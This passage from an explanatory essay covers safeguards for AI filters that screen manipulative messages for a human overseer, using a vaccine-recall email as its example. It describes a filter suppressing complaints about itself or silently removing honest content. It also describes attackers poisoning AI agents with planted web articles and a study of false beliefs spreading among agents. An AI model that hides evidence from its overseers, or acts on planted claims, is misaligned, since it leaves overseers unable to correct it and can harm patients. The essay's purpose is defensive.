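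The auditor should also sample what the filter let through. Only 10 of those 9,415 items are manipulative, so a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one. Planting manipulative and honest test messages would reveal more about the filter's accuracy, as long as it couldn't recognise them as tests. The auditor should draw both samples from the original mailbox, because the filter could otherwise select items that make it look more accurate than it is.

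### A second filter

A second filter could catch some of the first one's mistakes, provided it doesn't make the same ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with AI reviewers on 30 pieces of written work with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work caught 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they caught 56.7%. Of all the errors that either kind of reviewer found, both found only about 41%.

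Using a different model may not explain all of the improvement. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so a better reviewer might matter as much as a different one. Planted errors also differ from messages written to fool AI systems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. An employer who bought the two most accurate filters might therefore get filters whose errors overlap more than expected.

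In the worked example, suppose two equally accurate filters read everything, and only items that both flag go into quarantine. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 81 manipulative items and about 25 honest ones. For those items, even blocking would be better than flagging whenever k was above 2. But if the second filter also wrongly flagged half of the honest items that the first did, about 248 honest items would get two flags, and blocking would be better only if k was above about 20.

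*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using different models as reviewers isn't enough, because they also need something outside the work to check it against. The paper is about computer code, but the point also applies to the vaccine email. Two filters that judge only the email's tone might both miss a calmer version. A filter that can look up recalls on the regulators' websites is more likely to catch the lie however the supplier phrases it.

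### Material about the filter itself

The filter should not be able to withhold material about itself, though it could still add a note to a complaint. This safeguard deals most directly with the conflict of interest, and it works best if it doesn't depend on the filter's judgement. For example, the hospital could publish a separate address for complaints, where the filter can read messages but not block them.

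An attacker who knew about the exemption could add a line about the filter to every manipulative email, or try to persuade the overseer to turn the filter off. Sending these messages to an auditor instead of the overseer would reduce the danger, since the auditor doesn't approve orders and can compare the complaint with the original mailbox.

Some evidence of a fault won't mention the filter. A supplier might write "Did you get my last message?", which would mean little to anyone who didn't know that the filter had held the earlier email. The exemption therefore has to be combined with the audits.

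### When the filter believes the lie

These safeguards mostly address cases where the filter misjudges what it reads, but a filter can also start treating false claims as true. In 2026, companies in China published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* cites this case and reproduces the problem in a simulation.

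In the main experiments, one AI agent promoted an invented claim to five others. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web, where any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9.1%. After ten rounds of discussion, average acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and how the agents were connected.

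Stopping the agent that started the lie made almost no difference, because its articles and the other agents' memories remained. The researchers then compared four remedies.

| Remedy | Share of agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels on pages from official sources | 83.4% |
| A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
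| A correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

Corrections helped much more than general reminders, but more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the false claim after the strongest correction. The reminder seems to have done much less for AI agents than a similar warning did for people discussing politics, though the two studies measured different things. A general reminder therefore protects a filter only weakly. Its operators need a way to send it specific corrections, and they should then test whether it still relies on the false claim.

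The simulation was a hard test because the claims were about invented things that no background page mentioned, which left the agents little to check them against. A filter with access to the hospital's own records should do better on claims about the hospital's suppliers. But the experiment shows that a filter can be misled without reading a persuasive argument, and a few planted web pages may be enough to do it.

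A misled filter would be most dangerous if it could remove content. If the false recall fooled it, it might classify the vaccine manufacturer's denial as manipulation. The overseer could still read the denial and telephone the regulator if the filter only added a mistaken note, but if it silently removed the denial, she would see only the supplier's lie.

### Proposals for better tools

Barnes proposes filters that distinguish manipulative content from useful information, and hopes people will adopt them before AI becomes very persuasive. After that, she argues, whoever controls the most persuasive systems could take over any effort to make AI truthful. She is less hopeful about teaching people to resist manipulation, because she doubts it would work on a large scale. That objection is much weaker when the people being taught are a handful of overseers rather than the public.

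She also suggests a tool that rewrites text or edits video to convey the same ideas without the charisma and rhetoric. This would combine well with quarantine, because the overseer could read "A supplier says that two countries have recalled the vaccine and asks for a decision today" before deciding whether to open the original. The rewrite would remove the pressure but leave the false claim, so the overseer would still need a rebuttal. It could also distort an honest message, which is a reason to keep the original available.

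Barnes worries that people may come to depend on an AI assistant that filters most of what they read. An overseer could easily become dependent too, because the filter would save her time every day while its mistakes stayed hidden. If she regularly read a small, unfiltered sample of low-risk messages, she could compare them with what the filter shows her.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes several tools that would add information without removing anything. One would highlight misleading rhetoric and explain it in one line. Another would report how reliable a source's past statements had been. A third would trace a claim back to the evidence behind it. For the vaccine email, the overseer might learn that the supplier had announced two false shortages last year, and that every web page about the recall led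 back to the supplier's own press release.

Forethought estimates that highlighting the rhetoric in an hour's reading would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds. That is too much for most people to pay all day, but cheap for someone whose decisions could harm patients. Forethought also warns that errors can accumulate when AI systems build on each other's judgements. For instance, a reliability score might rest on a mistaken fact-check that relied on a planted article.

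It also proposes extending Community Notes across the internet, with AI systems writing notes and predicting which ones readers will find helpful. These notes are trustworthy because people who usually disagree rate them, and a single overseer can't supply those ratings. A hospital could do something similar on a small scale by having a pharmacist and a finance officer, who want different things from a supplier, rate a sample of the filter's notes. If only one of them found the notes fair, they might favour one side even if they contained nothing false.
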